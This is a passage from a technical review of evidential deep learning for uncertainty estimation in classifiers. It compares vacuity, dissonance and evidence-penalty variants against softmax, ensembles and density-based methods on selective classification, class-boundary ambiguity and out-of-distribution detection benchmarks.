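The researchers also tested how much the ranking varied between 50 separately trained softmax networks on a medical dataset. When 10% of the answers were wrong, coverage ranged from 56.4% to 69.3%. These percentages match 565 and 694 out of 1,002 images, so the dataset is almost certainly DermaMNIST. One evidential network had coverage of 63%, which is within this range, and the other had 56%, which is just below it. The comparison is rough because slightly fewer than 10% of the evidential networks'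 answers were wrong, but it gives no reason to expect better selective classification from an evidential network than from a typical softmax network.

### Vacuity compared with other scores

Vacuity does not depend on how the evidence is divided among classes, so it can miss likely errors on familiar data. In a ten-class problem, 100 units of evidence give a vacuity of 0.09 whether one class gets 90 of them or two classes get 50 each. But the highest expected probability is 0.83 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

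Carlotti and colleagues' theorem covers the extreme case of this. If every input gets the same total evidence ν, every input has the same vacuity, K / (K + ν), so vacuity cannot rank them. They prove a corresponding result for training examples that the network fits perfectly.

Real networks do not reach this limit. The theorem also assumes an unmasked penalty, whereas the standard penalty shrinks the evidence for inputs whose labels vary. In the two-class calculation above, vacuity rises from 0.04 to 0.80 as the true probability falls from 0.99 to 0.7. This may explain why Pandey and colleagues found that, when they trained with the penalty, accuracy rose as they lowered the vacuity threshold. Without the penalty, vacuity in their face-restoration model stayed in a narrow range near zero, and even the predictions with the lowest vacuity were unreliable.

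Few studies compare vacuity with simpler scores on the same network, so it is harder to tell whether vacuity works better in practice. The speech experiment by Hayta and colleagues comes closest. Ranking by the entropy of the softmax output gave 88% coverage, while ranking by vacuity gave 80%, even with the evidence penalty. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki ranked by variance, so their results don't test vacuity. None of these experiments compared vacuity directly with the maximum softmax probability, which most users already have.

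In a larger benchmark, Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a range of uncertainty methods. To score each method, they withheld an increasing share of the images, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged its accuracy on the remaining images across all levels of withholding. Here too, a single softmax network was highly competitive and scored above both the standard evidential network and Posterior Network. The methods that scored higher than softmax mostly relied on ensembles.

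This score combines ranking with accuracy, so a network that makes more errors scores lower even if it ranks them equally well. Some of the evidential networks' deficit on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, may come from the training problems that reduce accuracy when there are many classes. But the combined score is the relevant one for someone choosing a complete system, and replacing softmax with an evidential output made it worse.

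### An applied case: measuring brain tumours

The best results for evidential uncertainty on familiar data come from a system that combines several evidential networks. Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026) used it to outline meningiomas, the most common primary brain tumours, on MRI scans in *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*. Doctors monitor the volume of these tumours to decide on treatment, so they need to know whether an apparent change is real or within measurement error.

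The task is a two-class problem for every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. Each network outputs evidence for tumour and for no tumour, and adding one to each gives the two parameters of a Dirichlet. The researchers trained ensembles of five such networks on 1,655 scans from 788 patients. One ensemble used the same architecture five times, and a "mixed" ensemble used three different ones. They turned the output into a range of volumes as follows:

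1. For each voxel, draw 1,000 tumour probabilities from the Dirichlets of the five networks, choosing a network at random each time.
2. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these probabilities.
3. For the smallest plausible volume, count only the voxels whose whole range lies above 0.5.
4. For the largest, count every voxel whose range reaches 0.5.

This procedure calculates one end of the range by counting all the doubtful voxels as tumour, and the other end by counting none of them. The ranges tend to be wide because doubtful voxels are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

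The right test is whether the 95% range contains the true volume in 95% of scans. (The researchers call this share "coverage", but it is a measure of calibration and not the share of inputs answered.) On 68 test scans from the same institution, with outlines checked by neuroradiologists, the results were:

| Method | Ranges containing the true volume | Link with outline error (R²) | Link with volume error (R²) |
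|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed evidential ensemble | 93% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Evidential ensemble, one architecture | 87% | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, rate 0.5 | 72% | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, rate 0.2 | 66% | 0.63 | 0.54 |

R² measures how closely the width of the range follows the size of the error, with 1 being a perfect match. The evidential ensembles were much better calibrated than Monte Carlo dropout, which produced ranges that were too narrow. But they were not clearly better at identifying the scans with the largest errors, and for volume the mixed ensemble did worse than dropout. In the first column, the two evidential ensembles differ by only about four scans.

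The evidential ensembles were no less accurate than an ensemble of ordinary networks. The median Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.95 for the single-architecture evidential ensemble and 0.93 for the mixed one. It was also 0.93 for an ensemble of five ordinary networks with the same architecture as the single-architecture evidential ensemble.

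Guennoun and colleagues do not report how often the ordinary ensemble's ranges contained the true volume, so the improvement over dropout could come from using five separately trained networks, from the evidential output or from both. They chose ensembles because earlier work had found the uncertainty of single evidential networks unreliable. The ensembles also lose much of the evidential method's speed advantage because each scan has to pass through five networks, although the dropout method needed 20 passes.

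The calibration did not fully carry over to another hospital. On scans from 353 patients there, the mixed ensemble's 95% ranges contained the true volume for 72.8% of patients. The figure was 60.6% for the other evidential ensemble and 17.6% to 20.7% for dropout. The median Dice scores hardly changed, at 0.92 to 0.93. Some of the drop in coverage may come from image preparation, because the second hospital's scans had the skull removed.

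## What happens to inputs near a class boundary?

A classifier can give two classes nearly equal probabilities for different reasons. Suppose a handwritten digit looks halfway between a 4 and a 9. The network may have trained on many digits like it, half labelled 4 and half labelled 9, in which case the data supports an even split. Or it may have trained on hardly any digits in that style, in which case there is little evidence for either class. More training data would help in the second case but would not resolve the ambiguity in the first.

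A Dirichlet output can represent this difference. Ideally, the network would output something like Dir(50, 50) for the well-studied tie and Dir(1.1, 1.1) for the unfamiliar style, but a network trained with the standard loss often outputs the wrong one.

### Dissonance

Vacuity measures only how much evidence there is. To measure how far the evidence conflicts, Jøsang and his co-authors added a quantity called dissonance to subjective logic, and Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, applied it to evidential classifiers. It is calculated from the belief masses b_k, each of which is the evidence for a class divided by S:

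1. For every pair of classes, compute the balance, 1 − |b_i − b_j| / (b_i + b_j). It is 1 if the two belief masses are equal, and 0 if either of them is zero.
2. For each class, average its balance with the other classes, weighting each by its belief mass.
3. Multiply each average by the class's own belief mass and add up the results.

With two classes, dissonance is twice the smaller belief mass. Dissonance cannot exceed the total belief, so dissonance and vacuity sum to at most one. The table shows the two ties and a third case with a clear answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) uses nearly the same three cases to explain the measures.

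| Parameters | Top probability | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (99, 1) | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 |
| (50, 50) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

In an example from *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026), an image with evidence for both cat and dog had a dissonance of 0.70 and a vacuity of 0.28, so nearly all of the belief was in conflict. The same work reports a dissonance of 0.71 and a vacuity of 0.37 for a brain scan. These sum to more than one, which is impossible under the formula above, so dissonance values from different studies may not be comparable.

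### What the standard loss does with a tie

Dissonance is useful only if the network outputs plenty of evidence for a well-studied tie. Whether it does can be worked out from the loss. Take two classes that each have a true probability of 0.5, and assume unlimited training data and a network flexible enough to minimize the loss. By symmetry, the output has the form (a, a). The standard loss then has three parts:

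- The error part of the squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, whatever the value of a.
- The variance part is 0.5 / (2a + 1), which shrinks as evidence grows.
- The evidence penalty masks the labelled class, which leaves (1, a) for either label. Its divergence from the uniform Dirichlet is log a − (a − 1)/a, which rises as evidence grows.

The average loss is therefore

0.5 + 0.5 / (2a + 1) + λ(log a − (a − 1)/a),

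and it is lowest where λ(a − 1)/a² = 1/(2a + 1)². With λ = 1, a is about 1.12 and the vacuity is 0.89. With λ = 0.01, a is about 25 and the vacuity is 0.04. For small λ, a is roughly 1/(4λ).

The full-strength penalty thus produces almost exactly the output that would suit an unfamiliar style of digit, even though the network was trained on unlimited examples of the tie. The weak penalty produces an output close to the ideal for a tie. Collecting more data would not change either result, because the formula does not depend on the amount of data.

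Hofman and colleagues used both weights, training their standard evidential networks with a final weight of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. Those datasets have 10 and 1,000 classes, so the two-class figures don't apply to them directly.

The same minimization for less even splits gives the values below. Each cell lists the two parameters, the vacuity and the dissonance.

| True probability of the likelier class | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 |
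|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.12, 1.12); 0.89; 0.11 | (25, 25); 0.04; 0.96 |
| 0.7 | (1.9, 1); 0.70; 0 | (30, 12); 0.05; 0.53 |
| 0.9 | (5.4, 1); 0.31; 0 | (23, 1.7); 0.08; 0.06 |
| 0.99 | (24.5, 1); 0.08; 0 | (145, 1); 0.01; 0 |

If one class is certain, its evidence can grow without limit and vacuity approaches zero. Vacuity on familiar data therefore depends on how much the classes overlap and on the penalty weight λ. It rises steadily with overlap when λ = 1, but when λ = 0.01 it is highest for fairly clear inputs and lower for an even tie, so a user can't assume that more overlap means more vacuity.

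The strong penalty also suppresses the dissonance that should identify a tie. At λ = 1, the less likely class gets little or no evidence, so dissonance never exceeds 0.11 and no calculation on the output can recover the conflict.

The choice of penalty matters as much as its weight. With the logarithmic loss and unmasked penalty that Carlotti and colleagues analysed, the optimal output has the same vacuity for every input.

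### Tests with overlapping classes

If λ is zero, the average loss for a tie keeps falling as a grows, so a boundary input should get plenty of evidence for both classes. An experiment by Hu and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a small network on three overlapping clouds of points, using the squared error and replacing the evidence penalty with a reward for high vacuity on artificial outliers from a generative model. Vacuity was low wherever there were training points, including where the classes overlapped, and high elsewhere. Dissonance was high along the boundaries. The entropy of the class probabilities was high both along the boundaries and away from the training points, so it could not separate ties from unfamiliar points.

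They also found that vacuity was very low for CIFAR-10 images from the training classes, even misclassified ones, while dissonance was high for many of the misclassified images. So a network can distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence, but this one needed extra training examples to learn where evidence should be low.

The true class probabilities of real images are usually unknown. CIFAR-10H gives a better idea of them than most datasets because it records how several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) compares those labels with the vacuity of a related kind of network, also based on Dempster–Shafer theory. Average vacuity rose from 0.008 for the images that people agreed on most to 0.043 for those they agreed on least. The rank correlation between vacuity and disagreement was 0.28.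 On 1,514 pairs of sentences, where people judged how one sentence relates to the other, the correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.39 for the entropy of an ordinary softmax output.

The paper treats this as a success because vacuity is high where people don't know what to answer. It could equally be a sign of the problem described above. Vacuity is supposed to measure missing evidence, but people who disagree about a blurry animal know what cats and dogs look like, and their disagreement comes from the image. Ambiguous images may also be rarer in the training data, which would justify some extra vacuity. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

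Yoon and Kim tested this more directly in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*. They trained networks on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes clean handwritten digits with deliberately ambiguous ones, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. The standard evidential network's epistemic uncertainty overlapped heavily between the ambiguous digits and the clothing, and was high even for some clean digits. The network had trained on ambiguous digits but never on clothing, so this is the confusion that the derivation predicts for a strong penalty.

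### Caution at boundaries: abstaining and collecting data

Pandey and colleagues defend the standard behaviour. They write that the penalty is meant to raise uncertainty both at class boundaries and far from the training data, and that this helps prevent confident errors.

The defence is sound when the aim is to abstain. When two classes are equally likely, half the answers will be wrong however much data the network has seen, so there is good reason to withhold them. With λ = 1, a vacuity threshold of 0.5 would withhold answers for the inputs with true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 and give answers for the clearer ones. It would also withhold answers for unfamiliar inputs if their evidence is low, and a user who only wants to avoid mistakes doesn't need to know whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

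But this depends on the penalty. With λ = 0.01, a vacuity threshold would withhold the fairly clear inputs before the even ties. Vacuity also may not be needed for this purpose, because the expected probabilities rank the four inputs correctly at both weights, and an ordinary softmax classifier outputs class probabilities too.

High vacuity at class boundaries is misleading in active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Suppose a hospital can pay for 100 more labels and chooses the scans with the highest vacuity. With λ = 1, some of those labels would go to kinds of scan that experts have already labelled both ways many times, and the vacuity of such scans would still be 0.89 afterwards. The hospital would do better to choose scans unlike any it has labelled.

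Labels near a boundary help to locate it. Gao and colleagues therefore describe vacuity and dissonance as separate criteria for choosing examples to label. *Similarity-as-Evidence* (2026) compares them on brain-tumour scans, using a vision-language model that converts similarity scores into evidence. Choosing by dissonance alone gave the lowest accuracy, 89.1%. Choosing by vacuity alone worked well at first but levelled off at 92.6%. The results favoured starting with vacuity and moving towards dissonance later, which makes sense only if the two scores measure different things.

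This result comes from one dataset and does not use the standard evidential loss, and active learning tests an uncertainty score only indirectly. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares 14 methods on CIFAR-10H and finds that performance in active learning depends mostly on how close a model's predictions already are to the human labels, and much less on how well its epistemic score ranks its shortcomings.

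### Weighting classes by their evidence

Several methods try to improve the output for ambiguous inputs. The earliest of the three covered here is I-EDL, which Deng, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023). Their motivating example is an image that contains both a dog and a cat but is labelled only "dog". The network should output evidence for both animals, but the squared error penalizes all evidence for "cat".

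I-EDL weights each class's error by its Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the class probabilities depend on that class's concentration parameter. The weight falls as the evidence grows. If the network outputs nine units of evidence for each animal, the error for "cat" counts about a fifteenth as much as it would with no evidence, so training is less likely to remove that evidence.

The evidence penalty is unchanged, though, and still discourages evidence for the cat class. Ignoring I-EDL's extra term against excessive evidence, the weighting raises a from 1.12 to about 2.1 in the two-class tie with λ = 1, and lowers the vacuity from 0.89 to 0.49. This is an improvement, but the output is still far from Dir(50, 50).

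Deng and colleagues report that I-EDL raised accuracy from 83.6% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 69.3% to 78.6% on a few-shot task with ten classes and 20 examples per class. To support their claim about ambiguity, they show a few hand-picked images of digits and horses where I-EDL separates hard images from easy ones better than the standard method does. Their larger test of "noisy data" adds random noise to the pixels. This degrades the images but does not create a known conflict between labels, so Yoon and Kim's test on ambiguous digits is better evidence.

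### Several hypotheses in one output

Yoon and Kim's own method, F-EDL, replaces the Dirichlet with the flexible Dirichlet, a more general distribution. Besides the concentration parameters, the network outputs a probability p_k for each class and a single number τ. These define a mixture of Dirichlets, one for each class. The Dirichlet for class k has τ added to that class's concentration parameter, and its weight in the mixture is p_k.

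Suppose a digit could be a 7 or a 9, the concentration parameters are (2, 2), both values of p are 0.5, and τ is 16. The output is then an equal mixture of Dir(18, 2) and Dir(2, 18). It has one peak where the digit is very probably a 7 and another where it is very probably a 9, which no single Dirichlet can represent. Yoon and Kim show such an output for an ambiguous 9. For the same image, the standard network produced a single confident peak, and its second-ranked class did not look like the digit.

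Two peaks may not be the right output, however. They mean that one class is very probable but it is unclear which. If digits like this one are labelled 7 and 9 equally often, the class probabilities are known to be about 0.5, and the ideal output is a narrow peak in the middle. F-EDL's formula for epistemic uncertainty, which sums the variances of the class probabilities, gives 0.33 for the two-peaked mixture and only 0.02 for Dir(10, 10), although both have the same expected probabilities and the same total. F-EDL's loss penalises this variance, so for a perfectly even tie the loss would also be lowest with a single narrow peak.

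The table shows results on Dirty-MNIST. AUPR here measures how well the scores identify correct answers or familiar digits, so a random ranking of correct and wrong answers would score about 84% for most of the methods.

| Method | Accuracy | Right or wrong answer (AUPR) | Digit or clothing (AUPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 83.9% | 96.0% | 98.1% |
| Standard evidential | 77.4% | 95.2% | 92.2% |
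| I-EDL | 83.5% | 95.6% | 94.1% |
| F-EDL restricted to one Dirichlet | 83.3% | 95.6% | 97.9% |
| F-EDL | 84.3% | 96.2% | 99.8% |

I-EDL scored below plain softmax on every measure, even though it was designed for this kind of data. F-EDL had the best scores, but its lead over softmax was only 0.4 percentage points in accuracy and less than 0.2 in detecting wrong answers. Its lead was clearer in telling digits from clothing.

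Setting τ to 1 and p to the normalized concentration parameters turns the flexible Dirichlet back into an ordinary one. This restricted version achieved 5.7 of the 7.5 points that F-EDL gained over the standard network in the last column, and 5.9 of the 6.9 points it gained in accuracy. F-EDL also drops the evidence penalty, uses an exponential output and applies spectral normalization, so most of the improvement probably comes from these changes rather than from representing several hypotheses.

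In Yoon and Kim's plots, F-EDL's epistemic uncertainty was lowest for clean digits, higher for ambiguous digits and highest for clothing, an order they call ideal. By the standard of Dir(50, 50), though, ambiguous digits that are common in the training data should also have low epistemic uncertainty. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their method does not fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

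### Penalizing evidence for every class

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) object in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* that the standard penalty lets evidence for the correct class grow without limit. Their method, VI-EDL, keeps the squared error but removes the mask, so the penalty covers all classes, as it does in Belief Matching. They also replaced the network's last layer with one that compares the direction of an image's features with a learned direction for each class. This layer ignores the features' size, which limits the evidence.

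The effect of the new penalty on a tie can be calculated in the same way as before. With a weight of 0.1, which Tang and colleagues used for images of blood cells, the ideal two-class outputs are:

| Input | Parameters | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even tie | (4.7, 4.7) | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Certain class | (8.9, 1.3) | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Vacuity is now almost the same for both inputs, and dissonance clearly identifies the tie. But vacuity on familiar data now depends almost entirely on the penalty weight, and more examples of either input would not lower it.

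Like Deng and colleagues, Tang and colleagues tested this with noisy images rather than ambiguous labels. They added noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and measured how well vacuity separated noisy images from clean ones. At a medium noise level, VI-EDL had an AUROC of 81.5%, compared with 61.2% for the standard evidential network and 53.7% for softmax. It also reached 92.3% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy was 73.9% with only the new penalty and 80.3% with only the new layer, so the layer contributed more on its own. Their softmax baseline scored 82.9%, while Pandey and Yu obtained 95.4% with softmax on the same dataset, so the comparison probably overstates VI-EDL's gain in accuracy.

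## Does it recognise inputs unlike the training data?

An evidential digit classifier shown a photograph of a cat should output almost no evidence for any digit. Evidential networks usually give unfamiliar images more uncertainty than familiar ones, but the training loss does not guarantee this. In the broadest recent comparison, an ordinary softmax classifier distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones at least as well.

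The results depend on how much the inputs differ from the training data. Researchers call an out-of-distribution dataset "near" if its images look like the training images but show other classes, and "far" if they also look different. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is a near dataset and SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street, is a far one.

### The 2018 tests

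Sensoy and colleagues ran three tests. In the first, they rotated an image of the digit 1, which the softmax network confidently classified as a 2 and then as a 5. The evidential network's class probabilities fell sharply after about 50 degrees of rotation, and its uncertainty rose. The test used only one image, so it illustrates the intended behaviour but doesn't show how common it is.

In the second test, networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits classified images of letters from notMNIST. In the third, the network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes classified images from the other five. Every prediction in these two tests is wrong, so the ideal output gives every class the same probability.

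They measured the entropy of the expected probabilities, because the other methods don't output vacuity. This entropy can be at most log 10 ≈ 2.30 with ten classes and log 5 ≈ 1.61 with five. For each method, they plotted the share of images with an entropy below each value. The baselines were the softmax, dropout, ensemble and Bayesian networks from their accuracy comparison. In both tests, the evidential network's entropies were closest to the maximum.

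However, these plots cover only unfamiliar images, so a network that gave all classes equal probability for every image, familiar or not, would have had a perfect result. Evidential networks also have an advantage, because adding 1 to each class's evidence raises the entropy of all their outputs. With evidence of 40 for one of ten classes and none for the others, the entropy is still 0.87, or 38% of the maximum. AUROC avoids both problems because it compares unfamiliar images with familiar ones, and most later studies report it or AUPR.

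### Why success is not guaranteed

The standard loss covers only training examples, so the evidence for unfamiliar inputs depends on how the network extrapolates, and it can be far too high. In a network made only of weights and ReLU functions, with no constant terms, multiplying every input value by ten multiplies every logit by ten. Logits of (8, 1, −3) become (80, 10, −30). With ReLU evidence, the concentration parameters change from (9, 2, 1) to (81, 11, 1), and vacuity falls from 0.25 to 0.03, even though the new input is ten times further from zero than anything in the training data.

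The problem remains when the network has constant terms. As an input moves away from zero in a fixed direction, each logit eventually follows a straight line. If any line slopes upwards, evidence grows without limit and vacuity approaches zero. Extreme scaling is a bigger concern for tables of measurements than for images, because photographs have a limited range of brightness and many networks rescale values internally. Still, the example shows that distance from the training data doesn't by itself reduce evidence.

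Shen and colleagues found a similar failure when they trained several Dirichlet methods on 1,000 points in a plane, grouped in three separate clouds. Belief Matching, which uses neither out-of-distribution examples nor a density model, could not distinguish the clouds from the empty regions around them. A Prior Network, which trains on out-of-distribution examples, and two methods with density models were able to distinguish them.

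### Evidence as energy

Belief Matching nevertheless did well on real images, and Shen and colleagues offer an explanation of why Dirichlet methods can succeed at this task. They argue that these methods work like energy-based detectors, an existing way to find unfamiliar inputs with an ordinary classifier. The energy of an input is

E = −log S,

where S is the sum of the exponentiated logits in a softmax classifier, or the total concentration in an evidential one. A familiar input should have low energy and an unfamiliar one high energy. Vacuity is K / S, which equals K × exp(E), so ranking inputs by vacuity gives exactly the same order as ranking them by energy.

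The training is similar too. An energy-based detector minimizes the usual cross-entropy plus two penalties, one for familiar inputs whose energy is too high and one for unfamiliar inputs whose energy is too low. A Prior Network's targets also give familiar inputs lower energy than unfamiliar ones. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the ideal total concentration for a familiar image is 110, which is an energy of −4.7. The target for an unfamiliar image is the flat Dirichlet, which has a total concentration of 10 and an energy of −2.3.

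The match is only partial for methods that train without out-of-distribution examples, such as Belief Matching and Posterior Network. Their losses lower the energy of the training images but don't keep it high elsewhere. These methods recognise unfamiliar images only if the features that lower the energy of familiar images are weak or absent in them.

If the energy interpretation is correct, the details of the Dirichlet loss shouldn't matter much. Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing the KL divergence with a squared error between the logarithms of the output and target parameters. On real images, models trained this way detected inputs unlike the training data about as well as models trained with the original losses.

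They also trained on CIFAR-10 with λ set to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and averaged the AUROC over four sets of unfamiliar images: SVHN, pictures of clothing, Tiny-ImageNet and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Smaller values of λ generally gave better detection. The ideal total for a familiar image is 10,010 at λ = 0.0001 but 20 at λ = 0.1, which is only twice that of the flat Dirichlet.

This result makes vacuity hard to interpret as an amount of ignorance. Suppose a network trained with λ = 0.0001 gives an unfamiliar image a total concentration of 1,000. This is correctly lower than the totals for familiar images, which are near 10,000, but the image's vacuity is only 0.01, which suggests that the network has plenty of evidence. A user can still detect such images, but has to set the threshold from data, as with any other detector.

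### Density models and extra training images

Density models and out-of-distribution examples both address the gap in the loss directly and worked on the two-dimensional points. But on real images, Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage for either. The table shows AUROC averaged over five runs, with mutual information as the uncertainty score.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny-ImageNet |
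|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential | 96.2% | 86.3% | 68.7% | 73.7% |
| Belief Matching | 97.5% | 87.4% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| Posterior Network | 94.4% | 86.3% | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| Prior Network, reversed loss | 72.6% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 61.6% |
| Ensemble distillation | 95.8% | 89.0% | 78.1% | 76.6% |

The Prior Network's last score is the most surprising, because it separated Tiny-ImageNet from CIFAR-100 worse than any other method in the table, even though it had used Tiny-ImageNet as its out-of-distribution training data. The researchers traced the weak results to batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch of images. Removing it improved detection, but large image networks usually depend on it.

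Posterior Network has a different weakness, which Shen and colleagues showed by training a version with a two-dimensional latent space and plotting it. The density model gave high uncertainty to the empty regions, as intended, but the encoder placed unfamiliar images in the same regions as the training images, so they received plenty of evidence. The encoder learns to keep the features that separate the known classes, and it can discard the ones that would distinguish unfamiliar images.

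In this study, the Natural Posterior Network, a later design with one density model for all classes, tended to assign less uncertainty to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 17.8%, whereas random scores would give 50%. Hofman and colleagues obtained similarly inverted scores on CIFAR-10. However, Chen and colleagues report results for the Natural Posterior Network close to those of Posterior Network, so the failure may depend on the implementation.

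Every method in the table was much worse at distinguishing SVHN images from CIFAR-100 images than from CIFAR-10 images, except the Prior Network, which did poorly on both. Ensemble distillation was the best of the five methods on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, a version of it whose networks trained on different subsets of the data did slightly better.

### Which settings matter

Chen and colleagues tried to improve the standard method without extra data or a density model. They tuned the constant added to each class's evidence (0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST), dropped the variance part of the loss, and removed the evidence penalty. R-EDL includes only the first two changes, and Re-EDL includes all three. The constant matters most when there are many classes. With 100 classes and 100 units of evidence for one of them, a constant of 1 gives that class an expected probability of about 0.5, while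 a constant of 0.1 gives it 0.91.

They tested whether models could distinguish CIFAR-10 images, which were the familiar ones, from images in SVHN, CIFAR-100 and four datasets of traffic signs, faces, places and food. They calculated AUPR with familiar images as the positive class, although it is more common to use the unfamiliar ones. The table shows the average over the six datasets.

| | With the evidence penalty | Without it |
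|---|---|---|
| Constant of 1, variance part kept | 82.3% (standard) | 84.5% |
| Constant of 0.8, variance part removed | 83.7% (R-EDL) | 85.5% (Re-EDL) |

Removing the penalty adds about two points in either row, and the other two changes together add about one. The penalty therefore has the largest effect of the three. Although it is meant to teach the network to output "I do not know", it makes the network worse at recognising unfamiliar images. The gains are modest, though, and scores on individual datasets typically varied by one or two points between runs.

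Removing the penalty changed the amounts of evidence far more than the detection scores. The standard network's average rose from 285 to 1,172 units for familiar test images and from 29 to 471 for unfamiliar ones. The ratio between the two averages fell from about ten to 2.5, yet the ranking improved, which is possible because a ranking depends on how much the two groups overlap. But 471 units over ten classes correspond to a vacuity of about 0.02, so without the penalty a typical unfamiliar image looks well supported.

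Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty discards useful information by forcing the evidence for wrong classes to nearly zero. A badly written 3 may reasonably provide some evidence for an 8, and the amount of that evidence can help distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

Their results support this in a way they don't emphasize. For the standard network, vacuity and the top expected probability had almost identical AUPR on all six datasets, never more than 0.02 points apart. If only one class has any evidence, the top probability is

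1 − u × (K − 1) / K,

where u is the vacuity. The two scores then rank all images in the same order, so vacuity adds nothing to the network's own class probabilities. In Re-EDL, which keeps evidence for several classes, they differ. Vacuity reached 89.9% on SVHN and the top probability 87.8%.

Re-EDL was also competitive with an ensemble of five softmax networks, which averaged 84.5% over the six datasets. Its advantage came largely from far images. Re-EDL scored 89.9% on SVHN, compared with the ensemble's 84.8%, but 88.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with the ensemble's 89.2%. An ensemble of five Re-EDL networks averaged 88.4%, so the two approaches work well together.

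The penalty isn't harmful in every test. When Chen and colleagues added strong noise to CIFAR-10 images, R-EDL, which keeps the penalty, separated noisy images from clean ones with an AUPR of 93.5%, compared with 89.8% for Re-EDL and 86.5% for the standard network. In a few-shot task with five classes and five examples of each, R-EDL and Re-EDL scored about the same (83.7% and 83.1%), well above the standard network's 74.5%. The researchers suggest that the penalty limits overfitting, which helps when images are noisy or training examples are few.

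### Estimating density separately

Carlotti and colleagues returned to density models in February 2026 with a method called density-informed pseudo-counts, or DIP-EDL. They start from a count that would justify the word "evidence". Among n training examples, the number near a given input is roughly proportional to n times the density of the data there. Multiplying that number by the probability of a class gives the expected number of nearby examples with that label. The method works in three steps:

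1. Train an ordinary classifier to estimate the class probabilities.
2. Fit a separate density model to the training data, ignoring the labels in the final density.
3. For each class, multiply n by the density and the class probability, and add one to get the concentration parameter.

Suppose there are 50,000 training images in ten classes and the classifier gives the top class a probability of 0.9. At a density of 0.002, the total evidence is 100 and the top class's expected probability is 0.83. At a density of 0.000002, the total evidence is 0.1. The expected probability falls to 0.11 and vacuity rises to 0.99, although the classifier still gives the top class a probability of 0.9.

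Unlike Posterior Network, DIP-EDL uses a single density for all classes and trains the density model and classifier separately, so it works with almost any classifier. If both estimates become accurate as data accumulate, the Dirichlet distribution narrows around the true class probabilities, which does not happen with the standard loss.

For CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to 640 features from a large image network. Their results, averaged over four runs, were:

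| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, near (CIFAR-100) | AUROC, far (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential | 75.4% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| Posterior Network | 81.7% | 76.9% | 77.6% |
| Re-EDL | 89.4% | 86.0% | 91.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.3% | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| DIP-EDL | 95.0% | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| Ensemble | 96.1% | 90.7% | 96.3% |

DIP-EDL roughly matched the ensemble with a single pass through the classifier. Its lead over the other evidential methods is harder to interpret because their accuracy was much lower. The standard network's accuracy varied by 15 points between runs, which suggests that some runs failed. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the same method reached an AUROC of 96.2% on SVHN, 21 points higher than here.

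On MNIST, DIP-EDL scored above 99.9% against both Japanese characters and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The ensemble scored 98.3% and 99.7%, respectively. A harder test used light spectra from a telescope, with galaxies and quasars as the known classes and stars as the unfamiliar one. The ensemble was clearly better on this test, scoring 74.3% compared with 67.9% for DIP-EDL, and the standard evidential network performed at chance.

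DIP-EDL's ability to detect unfamiliar images comes entirely from its density model. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, removing the density model lowered the AUROC to about 50% for both near and far images, because every image then had the same total evidence. Removing the classifier left the AUROC unchanged. The same density model would therefore rank images equally well alongside a softmax classifier. The benefit of the Dirichlet formula is that it uses the density to make the class probabilities less extreme on unfamiliar images.

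### Standing against strong baselines

The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues is the broadest current comparison. It covers more than 20 methods, all using the same base network on each dataset. For ImageNet, the near datasets were SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain objects outside the 1,000 training classes. The far datasets were iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and Textures. The table shows average AUROC over three runs for some of the methods.

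| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 87.4% | 91.9% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Standard evidential | 86.1% | 89.0% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Posterior Network | 83.7% | 88.7% | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| DDU | 89.9% | 93.5% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| Ensemble | 90.1% | 92.8% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
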